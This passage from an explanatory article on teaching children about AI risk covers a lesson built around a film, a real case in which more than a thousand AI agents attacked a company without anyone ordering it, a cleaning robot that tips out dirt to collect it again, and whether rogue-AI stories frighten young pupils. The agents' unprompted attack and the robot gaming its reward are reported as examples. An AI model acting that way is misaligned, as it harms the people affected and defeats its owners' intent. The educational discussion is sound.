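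Pupils should then look for differences, or they may decide that the film has come true. The autopilot is a single machine with a glowing red eye, while there were more than a thousand agents, none with a body. Nobody had ordered the agents to attack that company. At the end, pupils revise their first drawing and explanation. They could also rewrite the scene so that somebody notices the problem in time, which would make them think about what that person needed to know.

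A few weeks later, the teacher could describe the cleaning robot that tips out dirt to collect it again, and ask the same three questions. Pupils who only memorised the lesson will talk about spaceships, while those who understood it will see that the robot is doing what its owners rewarded, and that the owners could have noticed the problem by looking at the floor. One such lesson covers only some failure modes, so another should start with a case in which a person misuses AI or trusts it too much.

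Nobody has tested this lesson. A fair test would teach other classes the July case without the film, since the real events might be interesting enough on their own.

### Could the stories frighten younger children?

There is little direct evidence on how rogue-AI stories affect students when schools use them. The closest is a survey of parents about the film *The Day After*, in which Cantor and colleagues expected young children to react mainly to how things look. A teacher of 7-year-olds should therefore worry most about a scary face or a loud attack in a story.

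Even adults can find these stories upsetting. One of the university students who watched "Hated in the Nation" described first reacting with "shock and fear". The episode is too violent for most school classes, and Sell was unsure whether even *The Circle*, a novel about data collection, was suitable for high-school students. Children at school also can't leave the room or change the film as easily as they could at home, and they may not want to look frightened in front of their friends.

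Lessons about AI do not have to be frightening. In the fifth-grade classes that Carrisi and colleagues taught without fiction, about five in six pupils said they felt comfortable during the activities, though this question was about the lessons rather than AI.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI isn't just robots* advises adults on talking to young children about AI. In a class of 10-year-olds its author once taught, a boy sincerely confused the Great Plague with a zombie apocalypse from television. A child like this might take a film shown in a science lesson as science. The article recommends pointing out ordinary uses of AI (such as a word processor suggesting the next word), talking about the silly mistakes AI makes, and not calling a voice assistant "she".

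This advice is based on classroom experience rather than a study of what calms children, and some of it is out of date. The article suggests asking children what a computer can't do and lists "Paint a picture" as a correct answer, which would puzzle a child who has used an image generator. Similarly, children who are told that AI is just a tool may hear on the news that AI agents broke into a company, and then doubt other things the teacher said. It would be more accurate, and perhaps more reassuring, to tell them that AI systems sometimes do things nobody wanted, and that in this case people noticed and stopped them.
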